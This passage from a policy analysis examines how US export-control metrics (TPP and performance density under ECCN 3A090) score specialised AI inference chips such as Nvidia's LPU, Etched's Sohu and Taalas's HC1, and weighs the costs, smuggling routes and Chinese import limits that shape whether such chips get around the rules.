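Even with this division of labour, the LPUs mainly reduce waiting time. ServeTheHome reports that the system's total output per unit of power falls as the LPUs take on more of the work. Patel and colleagues judge that LPUs on their own are uneconomical for serving large numbers of users, although customers will pay extra for very fast answers. For a Chinese developer, the LPU would therefore be less useful than the H20 for producing synthetic data in bulk, where total output matters most, but more useful for an AI agent that has to finish one long chain of steps quickly.

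### A slower LPU that would need no licence

Leaving SRAM out of the January rule affects only how officials review an application, which they can still refuse. ECCN 3A090 also leaves out SRAM speed, and that omission could matter more because 3A090 determines whether an exporter has to apply at all.

According to Patel and colleagues, the LPU's die is close to the largest that lithography machines can print, and its matrix-arithmetic circuits take up very little of that area. If Nvidia switched off slightly more than three-quarters of those circuits and left the SRAM alone, the TPP would fall to just under 2,400. On a die of 800 square millimetres, the performance density would be about 3.0, below the limit of 3.2 that applies at this TPP. The chip would then fall outside every paragraph of the entry that covers processors.

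The cut-down chip could still do about 300 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 2 for each byte it reads from SRAM. Single-user decode at 8 bits needs 2 operations per byte, so in theory the chip would generate text for one user almost as fast as the original. It would lose throughput when serving several users at once, because it could process only one token with each weight it reads before arithmetic becomes the limit, while the original can process about four.

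Nvidia would also face a licence requirement that the US government imposed on it directly, by letter, in April 2025. According to Intel, the requirement covers any chip with at least 1,100 gigabytes per second of input and output bandwidth, and Nvidia lists the LPU at 2,500. To avoid the requirement, Nvidia would have to cut the bandwidth of the chip's links by more than half, but the design depends on hundreds of chips exchanging results quickly. A chip designer that had received no such letter could keep its links at full speed.

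### Reports of sales to China

On 17 March 2026, the day after Nvidia presented the LPU, Reuters reported that the company was preparing a version of the chip for China. The report, carried by The Standard, cited two unnamed sources. One said that Nvidia could adapt the chips to work with other systems, but that they were not downgraded or made specifically for China. The source expected them to be available in May. Two days later, Huang called the report "totally false", according to an update to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia disputes allegation it is preparing a custom version of Groq inferencing* (2026).

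In August, the technology news site The Information published a similar story, citing two Nvidia employees. Business Today's *Nvidia Denies China AI Chip Rollout Report* (2026) summarises its main claims, that Nvidia planned to ship small batches by the end of the year and that several Chinese customers had already placed orders. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies report it will ship Groq-based LPUs to China by year-end* adds that the chip was reportedly unchanged because it already complied with US export rules. Nvidia had reportedly rewritten the software that divides work between GPUs and LPUs, so that the LPUs could run alongside processors available in China, where Nvidia cannot sell Rubin.

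Nvidia said on 20 August that the report was incorrect. A spokesperson said, "We have no LPU sales in the China market today", and that the company had "no China-specific LPU product in our roadmap".

Tom's Hardware notes that this denial is narrower than Huang's. The first part covers only the present. The second would be true even if Nvidia planned to sell the standard LPU in China, because an unchanged chip is not specific to any country and new software might not count as a new product. But Nvidia also rejected the whole report without saying what was wrong with it, so the careful wording is weak evidence of a hidden plan.

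The claim that the silicon already complied is also ambiguous. If it means that Nvidia could export the chip without a licence, it conflicts with Nvidia's specifications, which put the TPP at twice the threshold. The employees may have meant that the LPU was below both January limits and so could get a case-by-case review. That reading fits the calculation and would explain why both news reports described a chip that Nvidia had not slowed down. But it assumes that the January availability date does not exclude the LPU, which BIS has not publicly settled.

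BIS keeps licence applications confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether Nvidia has applied to sell LPUs in China. It is also not known which processors Chinese customers would have used with the LPUs. H200s would be the obvious choice for prefill. The US government approved H200 sales to a limited group of Chinese companies in May, but deliveries had only just begun when The Information's story appeared.

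Even with an American licence, Nvidia would need the Chinese government to allow the purchases, as with the H20. The Information could not establish whether Beijing would allow the LPU orders. Chinese companies such as Baidu already make their own inference chips, and in May Huang said that Nvidia had "largely conceded" China's AI chip market to Huawei.

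## Chips that fix one model family or one kind of arithmetic in silicon

Nvidia's LPU keeps a model's weights in SRAM, but its owner can still load a different model. Other designs are less flexible. Some chips run only transformers, one company has built a single model into a chip's wiring, and other chips replace multiplication with simpler operations. These designs test Gupta and Reddie's argument about specialised chips better than the Cerebras wafer did. Transformer-only chips score very high under BIS's formula. The other designs are harder to score because the formula counts multiplications of one number by another, and some of these chips do very little multiplication.

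### Chips that run only transformers

In June 2024 the American startup Etched announced Sohu, a chip that would run only transformers. Etched argued that GPUs use very little of their silicon for the most important arithmetic. By its count, Nvidia's H100 has about 270,000 circuits for 16-bit multiply-accumulates. At roughly 10,000 transistors each, they take up 2.7 billion of the chip's 80 billion transistors, or 3.3 per cent. A transformer-only chip can do without most of the control circuitry, which leaves room for more multipliers. The saving is smaller than the 3.3 per cent suggests, because the chip also needs memory and data links. The H100's largest cache alone uses about as many transistors as its multipliers.

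More multipliers mean a higher TPP. Etched said that a server with eight Sohus would process over 500,000 tokens per second with a 70-billion-weight Llama model at 8 bits. At 140 billion operations per token, the TPP of one chip would be at least:

500,000 × 140 billion = 70,000 trillion operations per second for the server

70,000 ÷ 8 = 8,750 trillion operations per second for each chip

8,750 × 8 bits = 70,000

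This score is about 15 times the limit of 4,800 and more than four times the H100's. It is based on the assumption that Etched counted prompt tokens as well as the tokens the model wrote. If Etched counted only the tokens the model wrote, the score would be 17 times as high, because its test used 2,048 prompt tokens for every 128 written.

To get below 2,400, Etched would have to remove more than 96 per cent of the multipliers, which were the whole reason for specialising. It could fill the empty space with fast memory, but the chip would then escape the limits for the same reason as the H20, not because it runs only transformers.

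Specialisation can help a chip use more of its rated speed, a benefit that TPP does not measure. Etched claimed that Sohu would use over 90 per cent of its rated speed, compared with about 30 per cent for a GPU. The GPU figure is low, since Ant Group's engineers got about 52 per cent from H20s when processing prompts. If Etched's claim is right, a transformer-only chip with the H20's TPP would process prompts about 1.7 times as fast as the H20, but only about a quarter as fast as an H100 running at 52 per cent.

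In 2024 Etched said that its chips would be useless if state-space models replaced transformers. It now makes inference chips for a variety of model architectures, according to SiliconANGLE's *Inference chip startup Etched raises $700M more at $21B valuation* (2026). Converge Digest's *Etched Emerges from Stealth with $800M Raised for AI Inference Systems* (2026) lists Mamba, a state-space model, among the models running on them.

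Etched's *From Zero to One* (2026) announced in August that the first rack of the new product had gone to the trading firm Jane Street. Etched has not given the chip's arithmetic speed in its announcements, but its *Frontier Inference Clusters* (2026) claims that running the circuits at less than half the usual voltage allows several times the arithmetic per unit of area of today's AI chips. At twice the H100's performance density of about 19, a chip of only 41 square millimetres would have a TPP of 1,600 and need a licence.

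OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, is specialised in a similar way, as it was designed exclusively for running language models. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) tested working chips in OpenAI's laboratories and called them industry-leading. Since Jalapeño competes with Nvidia's newest GPUs, its TPP is almost certainly far above 4,800.

### A chip with one model built in

The Toronto startup Taalas went much further with its HC1, unveiled in February 2026. The chip contains Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta language model with 8 billion weights, and cannot run any other model. The model's weights are in read-only memory, where the pattern of the metal wiring determines each value, so nobody can change them after the chip is made. The HC1 also has SRAM for the key-value cache and for small sets of extra weights that adjust the model's behaviour.

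The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026) describes the design, based on interviews with the company. A single transistor stores a 4-bit weight and does the multiplication for it. Taalas says the method is fully digital but otherwise keeps it secret. The company changes two of the chip's metal layers to build in a different model, and it says it can turn new weights into working cards in two months.

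Taalas lists the HC1's die at 815 square millimetres, with 53 billion transistors. *The path to ubiquitous AI*, by its chief executive, Ljubisa Bajic, gives the chip's speed as 17,000 tokens per second for each user. CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator* (2026) reports 15,000 to 16,000 on ordinary questions in the public demonstration, and nearly 20,000 on "what is 2+2?". Those readings came from the demonstration's own counter, so they only partly confirm Taalas's figure. An H20 running Llama 3.1 8B with 8-bit weights could generate at most 500 tokens per second for one user.

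The speed gives an estimate of how much useful arithmetic the chip does:

2 × 8 billion weights × 17,000 tokens per second = 272 trillion operations per second

TPP is this figure multiplied by the bit length, for which BIS uses the longer of the two inputs to a multiplication. Bajic says the weights are a mixture of 3-bit and 6-bit numbers, but Taalas has not published the bit length of the data they multiply, so the table covers several possibilities.

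| Bit length | TPP from useful operations | Performance density | Above the limits? | Share of peak speed at which the answer changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 816 | 1.0 | no | 34% |
| 6 | 1,632 | 2.0 | no | 68% |
| 8 | 2,176 | 2.7 | no | 91% |
| 16 | 4,352 | 5.3 | yes | – |

At 3 bits, the score is about half of 1,600, the lowest threshold. At 6 and 8 bits it exceeds 1,600, but the density is below 3.2, the level at which the chip would then need a licence. None of the scores reaches 4,800, though at 16 bits the chip meets the tests in 3A090.b.

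All these scores are lower bounds because the calculation uses what the chip delivered, whereas BIS uses the theoretical peak. The last column shows how much that matters. With 8-bit data, if the HC1 delivers less than 91 per cent of its peak, which is very likely, its real TPP is above 2,400 and it needs a licence. With 3-bit data, it would need a licence only if it delivered less than 34 per cent.

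The real peak could be far higher. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and each token goes through them in order. If every layer has its own circuits and the chip is serving one user, 31 layers are idle at any moment. With 32 users at different stages, all the layers could work at once, and the TPP would be about 26,000 even at 3 bits. The peak would be lower if the layers share some circuits, or if Taalas measured the chip's speed with many users at once. Without more detail from the company, an outsider can't tell whether the HC1 needs a licence.

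BIS would have the same difficulty. It normally takes the highest speed in the manufacturer's literature as the peak, but Taalas advertises tokens per second rather than operations per second. Someone would have to work out the peak from the circuit design.

The estimate shows that fast answers take little arithmetic. The HC1's 272 trillion useful operations per second are slightly fewer than the H20's rated 296 trillion, yet it generates text about 34 times as fast for a single user. Its advantage in total output may be much smaller, because an H20 serving a large batch could in theory produce 18,500 tokens per second across all its users, about as many as the HC1 produces for one.

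A model with 8 billion weights is also small by current standards, and Bajic admits that the very short weights make the HC1's answers somewhat worse than a GPU's. At 8 billion weights per chip, DeepSeek-R1 would need 84 chips. Taalas expects its next generation to hold up to 20 billion, which would cut that to 34. BIS would score each chip separately. The cards exchange data over an ordinary PCI Express connection and use no high-bandwidth memory, so they would probably also stay below the bandwidth limits that Intel described in April 2025.

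Taalas calls the HC1 a technology demonstrator and has offered access to it through a chatbot and an online service for developers. It planned to deploy a leading model on the second generation in winter 2026. In August, AMD agreed to buy the company, subject to regulatory approval, and said it would combine Taalas's technology with its Instinct GPUs (AMD, 2026). If AMD put that technology and a GPU on one integrated circuit, BIS would add their scores, and the GPU's share alone would probably exceed 4,800.

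### Whether a fixed weight counts as a multiplication

BIS's formula for a multiply-accumulate is D = A × B + C. A GPU's circuit receives both A and B, but the HC1's has B built into its wiring and receives only A from outside. A company could therefore argue that the HC1's circuit does not multiply two inputs and that the chip's TPP is close to zero.

Fixed weights can also remove most of the multiplications. A 3-bit weight has eight possible values, so a chip could multiply each piece of data by all eight once, and each weight's transistor could then select the matching product. In a layer with 4,096 outputs, each piece of data would take 8 multiplications instead of 4,096. Taalas has not said whether it does this. If it does, a count of the multiplications its circuits perform would be about 500 times lower than a count of those in the model.

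The Bureau of Industry and Security dealt with fixed weights in its 2022 rule. It covered "primitive computational units" with "zero or more modifiable weights", which includes units whose weights cannot change. A unit with N inputs counted as doing 2N − 1 operations each time it updated its output, and each modifiable weight was one of the inputs. Consider a unit that combines 4,096 pieces of data using 4,096 weights:

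Modifiable weights: 2 × 8,192 − 1 = 16,383 operations

Fixed weights: 2 × 4,096 − 1 = 8,191 operations

Fixing the weights therefore only halved the count. The HC1 would have fallen outside that rule anyway, because its PCI Express connection is far slower than the threshold 3A090 then set, 600 gigabytes per second.

BIS replaced this wording in 2023 with a simpler count of multiply-accumulates. The better reading is still that multiplications by fixed weights count. For every A, the HC1 produces the same D as a GPU would, BIS names application-specific chips among those it covers, and Bajic says that each transistor does "the multiply". On the other reading, a company could take almost any inference chip out of the limits by making its weights permanent, because only the attention step and the adjustable extra weights would still count. With 1,500 tokens of earlier text, attention on the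 HC1 takes about 13 trillion operations per second, which gives a TPP of roughly 210 at 16 bits. An exporter relying on the other reading would be wise to ask BIS for a formal classification first.

### Shorter numbers

Because TPP is calculated by multiplying by bit length, a chip that uses numbers half as long can do twice as many operations for the same TPP. The table shows the most a chip could do at a TPP of 2,400, the ceiling for an uncontrolled data-centre chip with one conventional die. The last column uses the earlier example of a 70-billion-weight model processing a prompt of 1,000 tokens.

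| Bit length | Trillion operations per second | Seconds to process the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 150 | 0.93 |
| 8 | 300 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 600 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 1,200 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 2,400 | 0.06 |

The H100 takes 0.07 seconds to process the prompt at 8 bits. In theory, a chip just under the export ceiling that worked entirely in 1-bit numbers could process it faster without needing a licence.

Both the weights and the data would have to be that short. Models with very short weights usually use longer data, often 8 bits, and BIS would then score every operation as an 8-bit one. Shortening the data as well reduces a model's accuracy much more than shortening the weights alone. Taalas is moving even its weights from its own 3-bit format to a standard 4-bit one.

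Using shorter numbers also raises a chip's score for a given amount of silicon. An 8-bit multiplier combines 64 pairs of binary digits and a 4-bit multiplier only 16, so a designer can fit up to four times as many 4-bit multipliers in the same space. BIS gives each 4-bit operation half the weight of an 8-bit one, so the TPP can double. A designer who switches to shorter numbers therefore reaches the limit with less silicon, but the chip can perform more operations at that limit.

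Models with weights only a few bits long already exist, and they run on ordinary processors. PrismML's *Announcing 1-bit Bonsai* presents 1-bit language models for devices such as phones and laptops. *Compressing an 11B VLM to 2.7-bit weights for Arm mobile CPUs* (Bhoot, 2026) describes fitting a model that reads text and pictures onto phone processors. The short weights mainly save memory, as did the 4-bit weights that LMSYS used on H20s.

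### Arithmetic without multiplication

The weights of a ternary network can only be −1, 0 or +1. Multiplying a number by one of these means subtracting it, skipping it or adding it to the running total, so a chip for ternary networks needs no multipliers. Suppose a chip handles 400 trillion ternary weights per second with 8-bit data. If each one counts as a multiply-accumulate, the TPP is:

2 × 400 × 8 = 6,400

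The chip then needs a licence, but if only real multiplications count, its TPP is zero. This question did not arise in 2022, when BIS counted additions and even operations on single bits. It is mostly theoretical for now, because ternary language models are largely research projects and their developers run them on existing processors.

Tensordyne, a company based in California and Munich, avoids multiplication in a different way. Its Napier chip stores numbers as logarithms, and adding two logarithms gives the logarithm of the product. To multiply 8 by 32, the chip can add their base-2 logarithms, 3 and 5, to get 8, the base-2 logarithm of 256. Adding up the products is harder, because there is no such shortcut for the logarithm of a sum. According to ServeTheHome's *Tensordyne Napier AI Processor Announced with Logarithmic Math*, the company says the method shrinks the multiplying circuits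 and leaves more room for SRAM.

Napier is nevertheless easy to score. Converge Digest lists its dense 8-bit speed as 2.1 petaflops, or 2,100 trillion operations per second:

2,100 × 8 = 16,800

This score is 3.5 times the main limit and slightly above the H100's. Tensordyne gives the speed in conventional units, presumably so that customers can compare Napier with Nvidia's chips. The unusual arithmetic therefore doesn't affect the score, although it could if a company published only tokens per second, as Taalas does.

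Napier's TPP is below the January 2026 limit of 21,000 for case-by-case review. It probably meets the memory limit too, since XPU.pub's *Tensordyne Napier* says it has four stacks of HBM3E, and the H200 reaches a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second with six. But Napier is not yet on sale. Tensordyne (2026) announced in June that it had taped out the chip (sent the finished design to the factory), and ServeTheHome reports that complete systems are due in 2027. The company's claim of up to 13 times the throughput of Nvidia's Blackwell systems still needs testing on those machines.

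XPU.pub also says that the company, then called Recogni, first used its technology for convolutional networks in cars and turned to transformers after ChatGPT appeared. A chip specialised for one kind of arithmetic is evidently much less tied to a model architecture than a chip with the weights built in.

### Analog computing

An analog chip can multiply without digital circuits. In a common design, each memory cell stores a weight as its conductance, which is how easily current flows through it. Applying a voltage that represents a piece of data produces a current equal to the voltage times the conductance. The currents from many cells add up in a shared wire, so a grid of cells does all its multiply-accumulates at the same time, inside the memory that holds the weights.

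In 2022, BIS had a separate test for analog chips. Analog signals have no bit length, so BIS multiplied a chip's trillions of operations per second by 8, as if it were working with 8-bit numbers. The limit was the usual 4,800, and if a chip had both analog and digital circuits, BIS added their scores.

A grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cells that produces new results every 100 nanoseconds does a million multiply-accumulates each time. Each counts as two operations, so the grid does 20 trillion operations per second. Thirty such grids do 600 trillion, and multiplying 600 by a bit length of 8 gives exactly 4,800, a threshold for total processing performance in the US export rules.

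In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security removed the analog test along with the rest of the old paragraph. The replacement paragraphs cover chips with "one or more digital processing units" and set no analog limit. Under a literal reading of the new text, only the digital circuits around the thirty grids count toward a chip's TPP.

BIS could argue that a grid is part of a digital processing unit if it receives and returns digital numbers through converters. It also still lists in-memory processors among the chips it covers. But the 2022 text treated digital and analog units as separate, and BIS kept only the digital ones, so the literal reading is stronger.

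The omission has mattered little so far, because analog chips are hard to use for large language models. Their results vary with temperature and small manufacturing differences, and their converters take up space and use energy. The thirty grids also hold only 30 million weights, while Llama 3.1 8B would need 8,000 such grids. Many designers of in-memory chips have switched to digital circuits, which are more accurate and count towards TPP in the normal way.

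### Skipping zeros

Sparse computing is already common in products on sale. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs since the A100 can skip half the multiplications if two weights in every group of four are zero, but this extra speed does not count towards their TPP.

A chip built to skip zeros wherever they occur could gain more. Suppose it does 290 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 2,320. If three-quarters of a model's weights are zero and the chip skips them all, it finishes in a quarter of the time, as fast as a dense chip with a TPP of 9,280, nearly twice the main limit.

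BIS has a good reason to ignore the speed a chip gains by skipping multiplications by zero. Most language models have few weights that are exactly zero, so a sparse rate would overstate how fast the chip runs them. The chip runs a model faster only after a developer sets some of its weights to zero, usually with more training to recover the lost accuracy. If a chip could process only sparse matrices, it would have no dense rate, and BIS would have to decide whether to count the skipped multiplications.

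## What holds back specialised chips as a way around the limits

The three chips that China has bought in large numbers without a US licence, the A800, H800 and H20, are all cut-down versions of ordinary Nvidia GPUs. Designs that fit Gupta and Reddie's argument better, such as the Groq LPU and Taalas's HC1, have no publicly confirmed Chinese buyers. This is partly because Nvidia could make the H20 by switching off circuits on a die it already produced, and customers could run their existing software on it. A company that wants to exploit a gap in the rules with a new chip has to pay for the design, write the software, find a factory and hope that the models and the rules don't change too soon.

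### The cost and time of a new design

Each new chip needs its own photomasks, the stencils that print its circuits. SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side of the Semiconductor* puts the cost of a set at over $10 million for a 7-nanometre process and approaching $40 million at 3 nanometres. According to Capital Brief's *OpenAI finalising first custom chip design, says Reuters*, a first production run usually takes about six months, and if the chip doesn't work, the company has to find the fault and try again.

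Estimates of the total cost vary widely. Tom's Hardware's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design* reports that the consultancy IBS put a fairly large 2-nanometre chip at $725 million. Semiconductor Engineering's *What Will That Chip Cost?* argues that such figures are too high. IBS's 2018 estimate for a 5-nanometre chip was $542 million, but its estimates for older processes had fallen steeply over time, and applying a similar reduction gives about $280 million. AI chips are also simpler than most because they repeat the same arithmetic block many times. Bajic says that Taalas spent $30 million and employed 24 people to bring out the HC1. Kowatek's *OpenAI's secret weapon against Nvidia dependence takes shape* cites a Reuters report in which industry experts put one version of a chip like OpenAI's at up to $500 million, and perhaps twice that with software and supporting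 hardware.

Designing a chip from scratch typically takes 18 to 24 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor*. OpenAI (2026) says that it and Broadcom took Jalapeño from initial design to finished plans in nine months. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, count from the first hiring, in mid-2024, and get about 16 months. They expect most of the output to arrive at the end of 2027, more than three years after the project began.

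### How many chips pay for the design

If a design costs F and each chip saves its buyers s compared with the best alternative for the same work, the number of chips needed to recover the cost is:

N = F ÷ s

The design costs in the table come from the estimates above, while the savings are illustrative. HotHardware's *China Shifts Stance On NVIDIA H200 Chip Imports During CEO's Visit* puts the price of an H200 at $30,000 to $40,000, so a $10,000 saving is a quarter to a third of that price.

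| Design cost | Chips needed at $5,000 saved per chip | At $10,000 | At $20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 million | 6,000 | 3,000 | 1,500 |
| $280 million | 56,000 | 28,000 | 14,000 |
| $500 million | 100,000 | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| $1 billion | 200,000 | 100,000 | 50,000 |

Suppose the architecture the chip is built for will last another four years. If design takes 18 months and the first production run takes six, two years remain for sales. If the project costs $1 billion and each chip saves $10,000, the company has to sell about 4,200 chips a month to break even. If the architecture changes a year earlier, it has to sell about 8,300 a month. And if there is a one-in-three chance that the market disappears before the first chip ships, the company has to sell 150,000 chips in total if the market survives, instead of 100,000, to break even on average.

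These numbers are large for a startup but small for China's biggest internet companies. The Institute for Progress wanted to stop H20 orders from three buyers totalling 1.33 million chips, and 100,000 chips is less than 8 per cent of that. Design cost probably rules out only small suppliers with uncertain customers.

A change in export rules can end a chip's sales as abruptly as a change in model architecture can, and rule changes did this to Nvidia's H800 and H20. Nvidia could respond each time by adjusting an existing product, but a company three years into a new design would have much more to lose.

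### Software

IBS attributes about $314 million of its $725 million estimate, more than 40 per cent, to software. A GPU buyer can use programs that others have written over many years, but each new chip design needs its own kernels, the small programs that carry out individual operations on the chip. Shan and colleagues point out that Meta's and Microsoft's AI chip programmes have made little headway, although they have been running for much longer than OpenAI's, so a lower price per chip is evidently not enough.

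This obstacle is getting smaller. OpenAI had no kernels for the form of attention that DeepSeek's models use until its coding model, Codex, wrote efficient ones without help from the kernel engineers. In under two weeks, the chip's output more than doubled at some settings. OpenAI supplied all the performance figures, though Shan and colleagues watched the runs in its laboratory. The tests used single requests with about 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, which are much easier to tune for than an AI agent's long exchanges.

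### When the models change

The HC1 is the extreme case of a chip that becomes outdated along with its model. Meta released Llama 3.1 8B in July 2024, and when Taalas unveiled the chip in February 2026, Bajic conceded that the model was "clearly not on the leading edge". Taalas's answer is to make replacements quickly, but the buyer still has to pay for a new set of chips whenever it wants a new model.

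A chip can also lose value while the architecture stays the same. Operators who use separate chips for prefill and decode have to guess how many of each they will need. If users start sending longer prompts, the prefill chips fall behind while the decode chips sit idle. OpenAI decided against this split because the mix of work had shifted so much as models moved from answering questions to reasoning and then to acting as agents. Shan and colleagues think that separate pools can still be worthwhile where demand is large and predictable. But a buyer whose uncontrolled chips are good only at decode has to split the work, and may struggle to get the controlled chips it needs for prefill.

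### Who would make the chips

A Chinese company could design its own inference chip to score below the cutoffs and have it made in Taiwan. But since January 2025, BIS has told factories to presume that advanced logic chips fall under 3A090.a unless they can establish otherwise, so a low score on paper is not enough by itself. If the company has the chip made in China instead, a low score gains it little, because BIS has no practical way to stop a sale between two Chinese firms.

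In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (September 2025), Patel, Kourabi and colleagues identified high-bandwidth memory as the main limit on Chinese production. They estimated that China had obtained 13 million stacks from abroad, enough for about 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs, and that 7 million of the stacks came from Samsung in the month between the announcement and enforcement of the US memory controls. They expected the Chinese memory maker CXMT to produce only about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 more 910Cs.

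Patel and colleagues also describe suppliers shipping high-bandwidth memory to China attached to chips that did not work and served as little more than packaging. They class this as smuggling and believe it has stopped.

A chip that keeps its weights in SRAM needs none of this memory, so the design is attractive to a country short of it. But it requires a great deal of processor silicon. Even if SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, could fit as much SRAM on each die as the LPU has, a million dies would hold only about 7,100 copies of a 70-billion-weight model. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to have spare capacity for millions of dies a year, but they also said that its yields on large dies were poor.

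### Training

Most inference chips cannot take over training, the job for which Chinese developers find it hardest to get chips. The HC1 cannot train models because its weights are permanent, and training on the LPU is impractical. At the usual 16 bytes per weight, training a 70-billion-weight model takes 1,120 gigabytes of memory, or 2,240 LPUs, before counting any intermediate results. OpenAI considered a chip for both training and inference but found the cost and timescale impractical, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI reportedly builds custom AI chips as it embraces AMD*, and kept Nvidia and AMD GPUs for training.

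China's decisions about which chips to let in reflect the shortage. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) said Beijing moved to allow some H200 purchases in July 2026 because it wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck". Patel and colleagues had already reported that DeepSeek's use of Huawei chips delayed the training of its next model.

Inference chips can still help indirectly by generating the model's attempts, which takes up nearly 70 per cent of reinforcement learning time. The training chips would then handle only the remaining 30 per cent or so and could support up to 3.3 times as many rounds of reinforcement learning. They would still have to do all the pretraining.

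### Beijing's limits on purchases

The Chinese government restricts foreign chips regardless of how the US classifies them. In November 2025, Reuters reported guidance that new data centres with any state funding must use only Chinese AI chips. Free Malaysia Today's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025) adds that regulators had ordered projects less than 30 per cent complete to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them. The guidance covered the H20, according to The Jakarta Post's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers, sources say* (2025). By then, Nvidia said its share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen to zero from 95 per cent in 2022.

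Policy on the H200 has changed every few months. The Next Web's *Nvidia's H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China* reports that customs blocked the chip in January 2026 and that two weeks later Beijing conditionally cleared more than 400,000 for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. In July, The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) reported that companies would have to state how many they wanted and why, and that the total might be under 200,000. By mid-August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000, according to a Financial Times report carried by The Standard, and Beijing wanted them to keep the rest outside the mainland.

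Beijing would have less reason to make an exception for a specialised inference chip, because it wants to protect Chinese chipmakers and inference is the work they can already do best. But it has not limited its exceptions to training hardware. In September, the industry ministry asked companies including ByteDance and Alibaba how many of Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500 chips, made for professional workstations, they planned to buy, according to AsiaOne's *China weighs allowing ByteDance, Alibaba to buy new Nvidia chips* (2026).

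### Smuggling and the other routes

A Chinese developer considering a new kind of chip also has to compare it with other ways of getting computing power, such as renting chips abroad or smuggling them in. Aarne and Petrie (2025) discuss smuggling in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a paper about a proposed security processor that would sit with an AI chip and prove how it had been used, or enforce rules on its use. They cite ECCN 3A090 to argue that governments can define which chips matter for AI. They write that its October 2023 revision "appears to have successfully covered the relevant chips", and that widespread smuggling then replaced lawful circumvention.

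Aarne and Petrie's judgement is about right for training from scratch, but it was already wrong for inference when they made it. Their paper is dated April 2025, and in the quarter that ended that month Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s, which needed no licence until 9 April. At $12,000 each, that is about 380,000 chips. Aarne and Petrie do accept that thresholds are imperfect and need regular renegotiation, and they offered 3A090 as a proof of concept, without counting the chips on either side of the threshold.

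Smuggling of restricted chips into China has become large. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up there. The public evidence is that China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports shipping to China. Some of that gap is ordinary bookkeeping. China records where a server was made and Taiwan records where it went first, so a server that passes through Malaysia appears only in China's figures. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, which need no licence. To pick out the AI servers, Nanos and colleagues divide the value of the servers by the number of units for Malaysia and Indonesia. The average is $350,000 to $450,000, a price that they say only AI servers reach. They estimate that the trade is worth at least about $11 billion in 2026.

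The average price suggests that many of the servers contain AI chips, but it isn't enough to calculate how many. The Chinese totals may also include licensed H200s. The published figures fall well short of 1.5 gigawatts. Maginative's *OpenAI and Broadcom to co-design custom AI chips* puts the chips for a one-gigawatt data centre at about $35 billion at Nvidia's prices, so $11 billion would buy roughly 0.3 gigawatts. The rest must come from earlier years, from re-exports through the United States, which Nanos and colleagues believe are the largest source, or from private data they do not show. The $11 billion excludes chips rented remotely.

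| Route | Scale | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-down GPUs sold without a licence | about 1 million H20s by early 2025 | outside estimate |
| Licensed H200s | roughly 60,000 to 80,000 in the quarter to October 2026 | Nvidia's $2.4 billion of sales divided by the estimated price |
| Smuggled Nvidia chips | at least $11 billion in 2026 | trade statistics |
| Huawei's Ascend chips | 805,000 in 2025 | forecast from September 2025 |
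| Chips built for one architecture | no confirmed sales | – |

Licensed sales to China could have been much larger. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) describes records of licences that BIS granted between December 2025 and May 2026, all marked "Approved, not shipped". Even barred buyers can get general-purpose chips. *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite U.S. blacklist, records show* (2026) cites procurement records showing that a blacklisted university with ties to the Chinese military bought H200s in October. A smuggled GPU can train and run models and works with existing software, so buyers would have reason to choose an unfamiliar inference chip only if it were much cheaper or much easier to get.

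### Why the obstacles may not last

Several of these obstacles depend on conditions that are changing. Transformers have been in use since 2017, far longer than it takes to design a chip, and demand for inference keeps growing. A large buyer can also easily afford the design cost. A gigawatt of chips costs $35 billion, so saving 3 per cent on one gigawatt covers a $1 billion design. OpenAI (2025) plans to deploy ten gigawatts of its own chips by the end of 2029.

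Jalapeño also avoids much of the risk of obsolescence, because OpenAI designed it to run language models in general. Shan and colleagues list the newer version at 13,400 trillion 4-bit operations per second, with a memory bandwidth of 15.4 terabytes per second. Its TPP is about 53,600, eleven times the main limit. But a designer with such a chip in production could switch off most of the arithmetic, as Nvidia did with the H100. Switching off 96 per cent and leaving the memory untouched would cut the TPP to about 2,140. On a die of 800 square millimetres, the performance density would be about 2.7, so the chip would fall outside 3A090. It could still write the 70-billion-weight model's answers at up to 220 tokens per second for a single user, almost four times as fast as the H20.

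OpenAI built Jalapeño for its own services. A cut-down version would still need scarce memory and the Chinese government's approval, but it would not need a new design. A company that already sold inference chips to others could cut down its own chips in the same way.

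## Rewriting the measure

A cut-down Jalapeño would need no licence because TPP does not include memory speed, and most of the other gaps also come from something the score leaves out. BIS could try to improve the score by weighting kinds of processor differently, limiting several properties at once, timing chips on real models, or revising its figures on a fixed schedule. American officials have some experience with this, because they have rated supercomputers for export since the early 1990s and once had to replace the formula.

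### The 2006 formula and its weights

From 1991 to 2006, exporters rated computers by Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), a count of theoretical operations per second. Officials worried most about vector supercomputers. A vector processor applies one instruction to a long row of numbers, and it ran many scientific programs much closer to its peak speed than an ordinary processor did.

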